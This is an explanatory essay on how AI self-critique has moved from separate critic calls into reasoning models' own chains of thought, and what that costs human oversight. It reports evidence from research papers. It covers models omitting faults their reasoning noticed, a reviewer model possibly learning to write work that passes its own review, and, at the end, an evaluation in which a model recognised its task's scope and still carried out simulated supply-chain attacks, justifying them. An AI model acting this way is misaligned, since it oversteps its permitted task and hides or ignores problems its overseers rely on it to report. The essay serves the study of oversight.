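# What happens to oversight when language models critique themselves inside their own reasoning

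## From separate critics to models that check their own reasoning

In self-critique, a language model looks for faults in its own work and repairs them. In 2022 and 2023, researchers mostly did this with a program that ran the model once to write a draft, again to criticise it, and again to revise it. Each run produced a separate text. Since OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, developers have trained models to check their own work within one long stretch of written reasoning, and some of the checking may never be written down. Overseers, the people or systems that must judge or stop what a model does, can read, log and act on a written critique. It is an open question how much of this they can still do when the model checks its work as it reasons.

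A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its context is everything it has to work from: the instructions, the question and whatever it has already written. A call is one run of the model on one input, with its own context and output. Nothing carries over between calls unless a person or, more usually, a program copies text from one output into the next input. Before choosing each token, the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer. Anyone with the output can read the tokens, but activations are lost unless someone with access to the model's internals saves them, and even saved activations are numbers that can't be read as text.

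A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer as it works on a problem. At first, users got one by asking for it. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) mentions prompts as short as "Let's think step by step", which substantially improved performance on complex tasks. Developers have since trained reasoning models, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought every time without being asked. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Scoring is easy when a program can do it, by comparing a number with the known answer or running code against a set of tests.

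### Critique in separate calls

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced what is now the standard example of a critique scaffold, a program that sends a draft through separate calls for criticism and revision. The same model writes, criticizes and revises the draft with no extra training, and only the prompt changes between steps.

In one of their examples, the task is to write code that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to N. The first call returns a loop that adds them one at a time. A second call receives the task, the draft and a few examples of good feedback, and the model writes that the code is slow because it uses brute force and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better. A third call receives the task, the draft and this criticism, and returns a one-line function using the formula. Criticism and revision then repeat for a fixed number of rounds (at most four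 in the main experiments) or until the feedback contains a signal to stop, such as a high enough score.

Writing M for the model, yₜ for the draft in round t and fₜ for the feedback on it, the two repeated steps are:

fₜ = M(feedback prompt, task, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(revision prompt, task, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

The critic sees only the task and the current draft, while the reviser sees the whole history. The critic's findings can reach the reviser only as written feedback. To test how much this feedback contributed, Madaan and colleagues made it generic or removed it. On the task of reversing a review's sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. The effect was much smaller on the task of speeding up code, where the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, respectively.

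Across seven tasks the scaffold raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average, but mathematics scores barely changed. On school word problems GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1% and ChatGPT from 74.8% to 75.0%, and in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source flagged wrong answers, GPT-3.5 improved from 64.1% to 68.9%. Because the feedback was written out, the team could also sort 35 failed cases from the coding and mathematics tasks by cause. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%, while the reviser misapplied good advice in only 6%.

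The critic doesn't have to be the model that wrote the draft. In a side experiment, Madaan and colleagues had a weaker model, Vicuna-13B, write the first answers to the mathematics problems, then had ChatGPT criticise and revise them. Accuracy rose from 24.2% to 40.5%, but because ChatGPT also rewrote the answers, the gain doesn't measure the effect of the criticism alone.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a scaffold that critiques whole attempts at a task rather than drafts. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third component writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The program keeps the latest reflections, usually one to three, and the actor starts again with them in its context until the evaluator judges an attempt correct. The evaluator can be a model or a plain rule. In a text-based game of household chores, the rule triggered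 a reflection if the actor had repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles or had taken more than 30 actions. With that rule, the system completed 130 of 134 tasks.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used a model's critiques of its own answers to make training data. The model first answered a harmful request, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then used a fixed instruction to have it identify what was harmful in its answer, and it wrote that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Next, they instructed it to rewrite the answer. They could repeat this cycle several times, each time with a principle drawn at random from a short written list. Finally, they paired each original request with the last revision, left out the critiques, and trained a model on the pairs. The trained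 model can give the better answer straight away, but the critiques that shaped it stay in the developer's files, where users don't see them.

### Asking for a correction was often not enough

The weak results in mathematics were part of a wider pattern. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied what they called intrinsic self-correction, in which a model reviews its answer with no outside information about whether the answer is right. They used the same three steps of answer, review and new answer. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell only from 75.9% to 74.7% on GSM8K, but it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round on a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense.

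Earlier papers had reported gains from much the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the stopping rule in those experiments, which ended the loop as soon as the model's answer matched the correct one, so a right answer could never turn into a wrong one. With that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the word problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer, and its changes spoiled correct answers more often than they fixed wrong ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

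"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" identifies a flaw in one of Self-Refine's experiments. The task was to write a passage that included 20 to 30 given concepts, but the prompt for the first draft didn't make this requirement clear enough, so the feedback step was partly supplying a missing instruction. With a better first prompt, the initial drafts scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. On math word problems, a debate in which several copies of a model criticised one another reached 83.0% using nine responses, while a simple majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

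These results come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, which were prompted to reflect and are not reasoning models in the present sense. Some samples were also small. GPT-4 answered 200 of the word problems, so its 6.5-point drop amounts to 13 questions. The finding is still historically important because it shows that a scaffold could produce a well-formed critique, ready to be logged, while the answer got worse.

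### How "wait" entered the chain of thought

Developers then began to train models in the skill that prompting had failed to bring out. OpenAI wrote in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of o1, that reinforcement learning had taught the model to recognise and correct its mistakes and to try another approach when the current one was failing. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems in a single attempt, compared with 12% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. OpenAI did not disclose exactly what the training rewarded, so outsiders had to infer the method. The Alignment Forum post *o1 a technical primer* uses the abilities OpenAI listed to narrow down the possibilities.

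DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published far more. Its researchers first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning alone to a base model that had only learned to predict text. Guo and colleagues rewarded accuracy and format equally. A program checked accuracy by matching the final answer or running code. To earn the format reward, the model had to put its reasoning between markers that separated it from the answer. They did not reward the content of the reasoning.

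For each question, the model wrote 16 outputs. An output's advantage, which determines how strongly training favours it, was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and twelve are wrong and score 0, leaving format aside. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right output has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The advantage applies to the whole output. If an output contains a "wait" followed by a repair that leads to the right answer, training reinforces the "wait" along with everything else. Training also reinforces a "wait" that did nothing, as long as the final answer is right.

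Reflection increased during this training. The team counted ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000 of 10,400. Over the full run, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In one sample, the model stopped in the middle of an equation, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and went back to the beginning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a separate analysis of the model, also found that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark the points where it reconsiders.

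Reinforcement learning probably amplified a habit of reflection that the base model already had in rudimentary form. The base model had read a great deal of worked reasoning on the web, including pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. Output length may also explain part of the increase in reflective words. Outputs grew longer throughout training, and longer texts contain more of most words. At step 8,200 the team also doubled the maximum output length, close to when the use of "wait" rose sharply, which may have contributed. Word counts also cannot show whether the habit corrects errors.

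R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the team prepared several thousand starting examples for the released model, R1. They sampled reasoning from R1-Zero, kept what was correct and readable, and had people and a language model rewrite it in a conversational first person, favoring reasoning that included reflection and verification. During the reinforcement learning that followed, they also rewarded the model for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance. R1's reflections therefore come from both a reward for right answers and a deliberate choice of style. Guo and colleagues warn that the vivid style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that it mainly reflects their own engineering.

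The two companies also differ in how much of their models' reasoning they let people read. DeepSeek released R1's weights, the numbers that define the model, and anyone who runs it can see the full chain of thought. OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought from users and showed them a model-written summary instead. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage, user experience, and keeping the hidden chain useful for its own monitoring.

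### One slip and four places to catch it

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24. It splits the problem into 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4. It miscalculates the second product as 58 instead of 68, so it arrives at 398 instead of 408.

A program could give the question and this draft to a different model, which writes that 17 × 4 is 68 and the total is therefore 408. A further call then produces the corrected answer. The overseer can now compare the draft, critique and revision as separate texts, and the program can hold the answer back until someone has looked at the critique. The overseer still can't see the computation that led the critic to its verdict.

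If the same model writes the critique in a fresh call, the file looks the same, but an overseer should give the critique less weight. The same weakness may well lead the model to 58 again, in which case it will approve 398. Even then, the file shows the approval next to the wrong answer, so anyone who redoes the multiplication can see that the check missed the error.

A reasoning model would more likely do everything in one call. Its chain of thought adds 340 and 58 to get 398, continues with something like "wait, 17 × 4 is 68", and ends at 408. An overseer with the raw text can find the slip and the correction, although both may be buried in thousands of tokens and no label marks them as a critique. The program could not intervene between the error and its correction because the call was still running. An overseer who gets only a summary learns of the slip only if the summary mentions it,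 and one who gets only the answer, 408, can't tell that there was a slip.

A model may also correct itself without writing anything about the correction. Its chain of thought might contain 398 and its final answer 408, with no explanation of the change. A careful reader would notice the change but could not tell whether the model had redone the multiplication or simply produced the right number on the second attempt. Or the model might never write 398. Its activations could favour the wrong product in earlier layers and the right one in later layers, so that only 408 appears in the text. An overseer could not distinguish this from a model that made no mistake without recording the activations and working out what they represent.

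## What an overseer gains from a separate written critique

The case for worrying about the move from separate critiques to reflection inside the reasoning has five premises:

1. A critique written in a separate call gives an overseer something useful.
2. Reasoning models now do the same checking themselves, within their chain of thought.
3. Reflection inside the reasoning gives an overseer less than a separate critique would.
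4. Cost, scale and new architectures are reducing even that.
5. Nothing else makes up for the loss.

If all five claims are true, oversight gets weaker as models get better at checking themselves. If the first is false, overseers lose little when critique moves into the model's reasoning. Higher scores after revision don't show whether the first claim is true, because a critique may help a model revise its answer without helping a person judge that answer.

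### Five useful properties

Five properties can make a critique useful to an overseer: it has its own record in a known place, it makes a claim that someone can check, its author is different from the draft's, that author starts from a fresh context without the draft's reasoning, and the process waits for the verdict. A separate call guarantees only the record. It lets a designer choose a different author, a fresh context and a pause for the verdict. Whether the critique makes a checkable claim depends on what the critic writes.

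A critique written in a separate call has its own output, so an overseer with thousands of saved critiques can count how often the critic approves without searching chains of thought. Developers can also make critiques easy to separate from the reasoning within a single call. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) describes one model that alternates reasoning steps with critiques of those steps, and researchers can pick out and grade the critiques. But the critic in that setup is always the model that did the reasoning, and it still has that reasoning in its context.

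A claim is checkable if it names a fault that someone can look for in the work, such as "17 × 4 is 68, not 58". "The argument could be tighter" is too vague to check. Approvals are much harder to check than specific faults, because someone has to search the whole piece for faults again.

A program can use another developer's model or a person as the critic, and it controls what the critic sees. It can send only the finished draft to a fresh session, or run the review in the original session with the whole conversation in context. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) compared the two and found that one review in a fresh session clearly beat repeated review in the original one. Repeating the review in the original session showed no evidence of improving on a single pass (p = 0.11 in the first run). The fresh and repeated reviews also differed in review language, so the new context may not explain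 the whole difference.

A program can wait for a separate critique before it acts. Google's coding agent Jules, for example, puts every proposed change through a critic before it finishes (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally*, 2025). A program could instead file the critique and carry on, but then the critique might help explain a failure afterwards and couldn't prevent one.

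### What models recognise and what they put into words

The first large test of whether written critiques help people judge a model's work predates reasoning models. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3-style models to summarise one aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries. In one example, the summary gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

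Labelers hired by OpenAI read summaries and wrote down every fault they could find. Some worked alone, and others also saw eight critiques written by a model. Those who saw the critiques found about 50% more faults and took little extra time. Labelers working alone found fault with 54% of the model's own summaries, compared with 78% for those who saw the critiques.

To test whether labelers with help were accepting bad criticisms, the team had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. Labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so labelers found more flaws with almost no loss of accuracy. This is good evidence for the first premise, although labelers with help still missed more than half of the planted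 flaws. Across all the summaries, most of the additional faults found with help were minor.

Saunders and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model points out every fault it can recognise. They compared three abilities: generating an answer (G), recognising whether an answer is flawed (D, for discrimination) and criticising it in words (C). To put these on one scale, they had a model write two answers to each question and measured the quality of the one that each ability would select:

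G = quality of an answer taken at random

D = quality of the answer that the model rates less likely to be flawed

C = quality of the answer that draws the less severe critique, after a person has judged whether each critique is valid and how severe it is

One measure of quality was the win rate against a random pick from the same pair. On that measure G is 50%, and a perfect selector reaches only 75%, because half the time the random pick is the same answer and counts as a tie. The gaps are the differences between G, D and C. If D is higher than C, the model's yes-or-no judgement selects better answers than its critiques do, which suggests that the model detects faults that its critiques don't mention.

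Recognition (D) and critique (C) both beat generation (G) wherever the models could do the task at all. D beat C on the summaries and on a type of logic puzzle, but C beat D on addition and on a reading-comprehension test. Saunders and colleagues repeated the measurements on five models of increasing capability and found no clear trend of critique catching up with recognition. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. But the gap between D and C on summaries stayed about the same. It may have narrowed on most of the tasks whose answers a program could check, though the reading test showed the opposite trend.

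The gap between D and C roughly measures what a model can detect but leaves out of its critiques. A model might rate a summary as poor based on the writing style of the labeler who wrote it, without identifying a particular fault, and this would inflate D. C has an advantage too, because a person or a program discards invalid critiques before they count, which could explain why C was higher than D on the easier tasks.

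In another test, on pairs of honest and misleading summaries, the model's yes-or-no score identified the honest one more reliably than its ratings of its own critiques did. An overseer who only wants to filter answers may do better with the score. But the score comes with no reasons for an overseer to check if they doubt it.

### CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI moved from summaries to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written for real requests. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review, then rated several critiques of the altered program without knowing who or what had written them. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, to write critiques that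 the reward model scored highly.

In one published sample, a function is supposed to open files only inside the folder /safedir, and it checks that the file's path begins with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a user could bypass this check with a similarly named folder. Anyone can confirm the problem by trying a path such as /safedir-old/notes.txt, which passes the check. In the same critique, CriticGPT overstated other issues, including the function's use of read-only mode.

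On programs with inserted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues describe them as typical of OpenAI's contractors and acknowledge that some people could surely do better.

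The lead was smaller on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made on its own and an earlier rater had noticed. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques of these bugs to human ones in 63% of cases. They preferred them to ChatGPT's critiques equally often, which OpenAI attributed partly to CriticGPT making fewer trivial complaints and inventing fewer problems. The natural bugs are the fairer test because the inserted bugs resembled the ones CriticGPT had trained on. But a person had already caught every natural bug in the test, and an overseer most needs help with bugs that people have missed.

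CriticGPT also reported bugs that weren't there. The study shows how often in charts, without stating the rates as numbers, but the order is clear. ChatGPT invented the most problems, then CriticGPT, then people who started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it, and people working alone invented the fewest. McAleese and colleagues called the rate for CriticGPT "still quite high". Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs and contained more false ones. To control this, the team generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and kept the one with the highest value of

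predicted rating + length modifier × number of passages criticised

A higher length modifier produces longer critiques that report more real bugs but also more invented ones. The study doesn't establish which setting is best for users. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's output got a better trade-off between real and invented bugs than the model alone did at any setting, because they deleted many of its comments.

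The team also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the example with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of examples rated flawless by a similar amount only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the first covers only examples that the critic had flagged, but they show that the critic could direct people to errors that first raters had missed.

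Written critiques were much less useful on hard problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competition problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic gave no significant help, and the critic couldn't find the bugs either.

McAleese and colleagues also studied the gap between recognition and critique. They trained classifiers to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A model's critiques can evidently find flaws that its yes-or-no judgement misses, which makes the 2022 gap harder to interpret.

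### Measurements since 2025

OpenAI has since put a successor to CriticGPT into everyday use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes this reviewer, which checks code written by people and by Codex, the company's coding agent. Unlike CriticGPT, which was given only short programs, it can read a whole code repository and run the code. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI.

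The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written changes. These response rates measure whether people found the comments worth acting on. They don't measure accuracy, because an author may follow bad advice or ignore a correct comment about something trivial.

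Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs so that people would keep reading its comments. They estimate the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a real bug saves 30 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with a 60% chance of being right saves an average of 18 − 5 − 4 = 9 minutes. At 25%, the average is 7.5 − 5 − 7.5 = −5 minutes, so the reviewer should withhold the comment. An overseer who sees no comment therefore can't assume that the reviewer found no possible bugs.

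Researchers have also tried to score the text of critiques directly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) sets out a comparison with critiques that people wrote, counting how many of the model's points match theirs and how many of theirs the model covers. *EnGRICH* (2026), from October, has GPT-5.5 turn human feedback into a checklist and match the critique's claims to it. With M for the total strength of the matches, a for the number of claims and h for the number of items on the checklist, the score is

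F1 = 2M / (a + h)

A critique that makes three claims, each fully matching an item on a five-item checklist, scores 6/8, or 0.75. If it adds a fourth claim about a real flaw that the people who wrote the checklist overlooked, its score falls to 6/9, or 0.67. The score thus penalises the kind of finding an overseer would value most. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) avoids this by scoring critiques on the quality of the revised answer, alongside human ratings. But that measures how useful a critique is to the model revising the answer, which may differ from how useful it is to a person.

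The difficulty of critique also varies with the quality of the work under review. *MM-CRITIC* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, found that critiques of middling answers scored lower than critiques of good or bad ones. Models also did worse at identifying and correcting errors than in the benchmark's main evaluation. Overseers are likely to want the most help with middling answers, where the faults are less obvious.

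### A critique is generated text too

A serious objection to all of this evidence is that the critic is also a language model, so its critique comes from the same kind of unreadable computation as the draft. The critic may reach a verdict first and then produce plausible reasons for it.

Training may make matters worse. CriticGPT learned to write critiques that contractors would rate highly, and such critiques are accurate only to the extent that contractors can tell real bugs from convincing invented ones. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when they had no known bug to check against. Saunders and colleagues had already warned that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. On this view, ungraded reasoning might be more candid than a graded critique.

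Many critics are now reasoning models, and their critiques can also omit problems they noticed in their reasoning. *RPCBench* (2026) tested seven models on requests for recommendations that contained a faulty premise. In 27% of the responses where the reasoning identified the fault, the final answer didn't mention it. The models had to raise the problem unprompted, so a critic told to look for faults might omit fewer.

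If one model both writes and reviews, it may also learn to produce work that gets past its own review. This concern applies to Codex, which uses the same underlying model to write and review code. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure the problem. They compare how often the reviewer's comments prove useful on Codex's code and on human code, and conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. The two rates, 46% and 53%, are close enough to support that conclusion, but they can't rule out a weakness that affects only a few serious bugs.

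The objection rules out treating a critique as an account of how the critic reached its verdict, but it casts far less doubt on specific claims about the work. An overseer can run the function with /safedir-old and watch it fail, whatever process led CriticGPT to mention the problem. The planted flaws are strong evidence for the same reason, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each summary and didn't have to trust the critic. An overseer can't check an approval this way, and a list of real faults may leave out the worst one. The first premise therefore holds for faults that the critique names and the overseer can verify. It is much weaker for approvals, and weaker still for work like the competition problems, where neither the critic nor the overseer could find the bug.

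A separate written critique gives an overseer a record of what the critic reported, even if the report is wrong. If the critic invents a bug, the false claim stays in the record, and the overseer can count it against the critic later. The critique can also come from a different author than the draft, which matters more when any single critic may be unreliable. If two critics disagree, the disagreement at least shows a person where to look, but a second critic adds little if it shares the first one's blind spots, and models often favour errors like their own. Giving the critic a fresh context keeps the draft's reasoning from swaying it, but its training still shapes what it writes.

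The program can hold work back regardless of how the critic reached its verdict. But if the critic's approval is enough to release the work, the pause is no more useful than that approval. The pause is more useful when a person or a set of tests checks the faults the critic named before the work is released.

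## Whether reflection inside the reasoning corrects errors

The second premise is that reasoning models now do the checking that a separate critic used to do. They write a lot of text that looks like checking. Researchers can test whether this text corrects errors by following what happens to an answer once the model starts re-examining it.

### Tracking an answer through the reasoning

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, used a language model to mark every line in chains of thought that stated an answer to the question. They called each of these a candidate answer and treated the text between consecutive candidates as a reflection. A rule-based program then labelled each candidate right (T) or wrong (F), which gives five possible changes from one candidate to the next.

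An invented trace can show all five. A model again multiplies 17 by 24, starting from the same false premise that 17 × 4 is 58.

| What the model writes | Candidate | Change | Kind of reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 + 58 = 398. | 398 | none yet | first candidate |
| Let me check: 340 + 58 is 398. | 398 | F→F, same answer | confirmatory |
| Wait, 17 × 4 is 68, so 340 + 68 = 418. | 418 | F→F, different answer | neither |
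| No, 340 + 68 is 408. | 408 | F→T | corrective |
| Another way: 17 × 25 is 425, minus 17 is 408. | 408 | T→T | confirmatory |
| But 17 × 25 is 415, so the answer is 398. | 398 | T→F | neither |

A reflection is confirmatory if it leaves the candidate answer unchanged, whether right or wrong, and corrective if it turns a wrong answer into a right one. In this trace, the model finds its real mistake, fixes it, confirms the fix and then undoes it, so its final answer is no better than its first. Counting corrections is therefore not enough to show whether reflection improves the final answer. Kang and colleagues also compared the accuracy of first and final answers.

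### Eight models on mathematics problems

The study covered eight open models, from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Some, such as DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, had learned to reason by reinforcement learning, and others by imitating the outputs of a stronger model. Each model produced 3,427 chains of thought on five sets of mathematics problems. It made 32 attempts at each of the 60 problems in the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, four at each of 83 problems from another American competition, and one at each of 675 olympiad problems and 500 easier problems from MATH500.

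Four people checked 426 of the extracted candidates and accepted 94% of them. Kang and colleagues also tried two extraction models with two prompts each, and the position of the first candidate hardly changed.

Over 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, and corrective ones mostly made up less than 2%. Reflection took between 16.8% and 47.8% of a model's tokens, though the average token counts in the paper's appendix imply a lower range of about 15% to 41%. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points between the first candidate answer and the final one.

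The 90% figure overstates the problem. Most first candidates were already right, so even a perfect checker would have confirmed them. The extraction prompt also asked for every restatement of an answer, so a closing line such as "therefore the answer is 408" counts as a new candidate and adds a confirmatory reflection, even though it only repeats the answer.

A fairer measure is the share of the initial error rate that reflection removed. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 81.2% at the first candidate answer to 84.7% at the end, which removed 3.5 of 18.8 percentage points of error, or about 19%. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the largest and most accurate model, rose from 89.1% to 90.6%, which removed about 14%. For the two weakest models, the figure is about 7%. These figures are net of right answers that reflection changed to wrong ones. Reflection does correct errors, but in every model more than four-fifths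 of the initial error rate remained.

An overseer who knows only that Qwen3-8B has stated an answer to one of these problems should think it about 81% likely to be right. After the model has finished re-examining the answer, often over thousands of tokens, the overseer should raise that estimate to about 85%. The tone of the text suggests a much larger increase.

The benefit also varied widely between problem sets. On the olympiad problems, reflection added between 3.4 and 8.6 points, but on the 2024 AIME it added at most 2.1 and lowered one model's score by 1.2. Six of the eight models rechecked more on easier problems, stating more candidate answers per attempt on MATH500 than on the harder 2024 AIME. Magistral-Small, from the French company Mistral, averaged 9.3 candidates on MATH500 and 3.9 on the AIME.

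### Why training on reflection still helps

Models trained on long, reflective chains of thought do better, which is odd if reflection changes so little. Kang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on example texts to imitate. They collected chains of thought in which the right answer appeared more than six times, then made six versions of each, ending after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. The model that had written the chain then gave a final answer from each cut. That answer differed from the candidate at the cut in fewer than 0.5% of cases, which is good evidence that a candidate is the answer the model would have given at that point.

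This produced six training sets that differed in how much reflection they contained. Each had 28 million tokens, so the set with the most reflection covered 3,405 problems and the set with the least covered 6,754. Two small models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, were trained on each set.

Models trained on the most reflection scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and better correction afterwards for only 0.3. When the training texts came from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Qwen3-8B, correction accounted for more of the gain, 1.15 of 3.8 points. Reinforcement learning also mainly improved first answers. In two models that Kang and colleagues compared before and after it, first answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3.

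They then tried to teach correction directly. For each of about 6,000 problems, they had one chain of thought that contained a correction and one that only confirmed a right answer, and they varied the share with corrections in the training data from 0% to 100%. Changing the share made almost no difference. Even when every training example contained a correction, the candidate answer after a wrong one was right about 5% of the time for the Llama model and about 4% for the Qwen model.

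Kang and colleagues suggest that reflective texts show a model several routes to the same answer, which makes it better at finding one on the first try. Whatever the explanation, this improvement gives developers a reason to keep training on reflective text even if the reflection does little checking. An overseer therefore can't assume that reflection works as a check just because a model produces it.

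### Stopping at the first answer

If most reflection only confirms an earlier answer, an operator can save money by cutting it short. Kang and colleagues built a system that does this for Qwen3-8B. One small model detects candidate answers in the reasoning, and a second predicts from the question alone whether reflection is likely to lead to a correction. The system ends the reasoning at the first candidate if the second model predicts that a correction is unlikely, and at the third otherwise.

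The system used 24.5% fewer tokens, and average accuracy fell by 2.9 points, from 84.7% to 81.8%. On the 2025 AIME, it fell by 5 points. Always stopping at the first candidate reduced token use by 29.9% and accuracy by 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 points that reflection had added for the same model. Looser settings could reduce token use by 40.7%, but they lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

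Early stopping, one of several ways to shorten written reflection, has a mixed effect on oversight. Most of the text it removes would have shown only that the model kept its answer, but it also removes the few corrections, along with the record that the first answer was wrong.

### Naming a fault and carrying on

When a reflection confirms the model's earlier answer, the model may have found nothing wrong, or it may have written down a problem and kept going anyway. Ignoring a problem it has written down is a separate failure, and a more useful one for an overseer, who can still read the warning.

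In a study of how well models can follow instructions about their own reasoning, researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 not to use the word "XOR", the name of a logical operation, while it reasoned. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that the model used the word several times, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already", and then used it four more times. The example is minor, and the problem may have been hard to discuss without the word, but the model kept breaking the rule after correctly writing that it had done so.

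In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) looked for this failure on a larger scale. They asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made up of trick questions. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and couldn't copy an existing question.

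Eight models each wrote four questions per session, and three of them, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged all the questions, including their own. When a question failed, the model that wrote it explained what had gone wrong, wrote advice for itself, and tried again with that advice. Over 64 sessions the average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%. But 567 second attempts still failed, 85.36% of them in the same way as before.

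That rate of repeated failures is about 11 points above chance, because a few kinds of failure were so common that a second failure would match the first 74.69% of the time by chance. Asking for another try without giving advice worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice, which suggests that much of the improvement came from having a second chance rather than from the advice. The judging was also imperfect, since human raters agreed only moderately with the three judges.

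One of o4-mini's attempts shows a different problem, which is that the check itself can be wrong. The model chose a riddle about lily pads that double in area every day. Its reasoning included the rule against copying and the claim that the riddle wasn't in the test, but the riddle is one of the test's standard questions. On its next attempt, the model chose the same riddle with the same justification. An overseer who saw only that the reasoning included a check against the rule would have been misled.

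The experiment used separate calls, so its result is evidence against critique scaffolds as well as against reflection within the reasoning. A model may fail to follow a correct diagnosis whether the diagnosis appears in its own reasoning or in a separate call. But a scaffold can at least reject a question that has failed twice.

### Recognised limits in 2026 models

The same failure matters much more when a model can act. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a cybersecurity evaluation and checked whether it attacked targets outside the task. A language model simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk, and the classifiers meant to block such attacks were off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting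 malicious code in software that other people install.

AISI said that Astra often recognised the scope of the task in its reasoning and still went beyond it, according to Financial Express, an Indian newspaper. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* says "sometimes" instead of "often", so the frequency is uncertain. It also reports that Astra gave reasons for proceeding, such as that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

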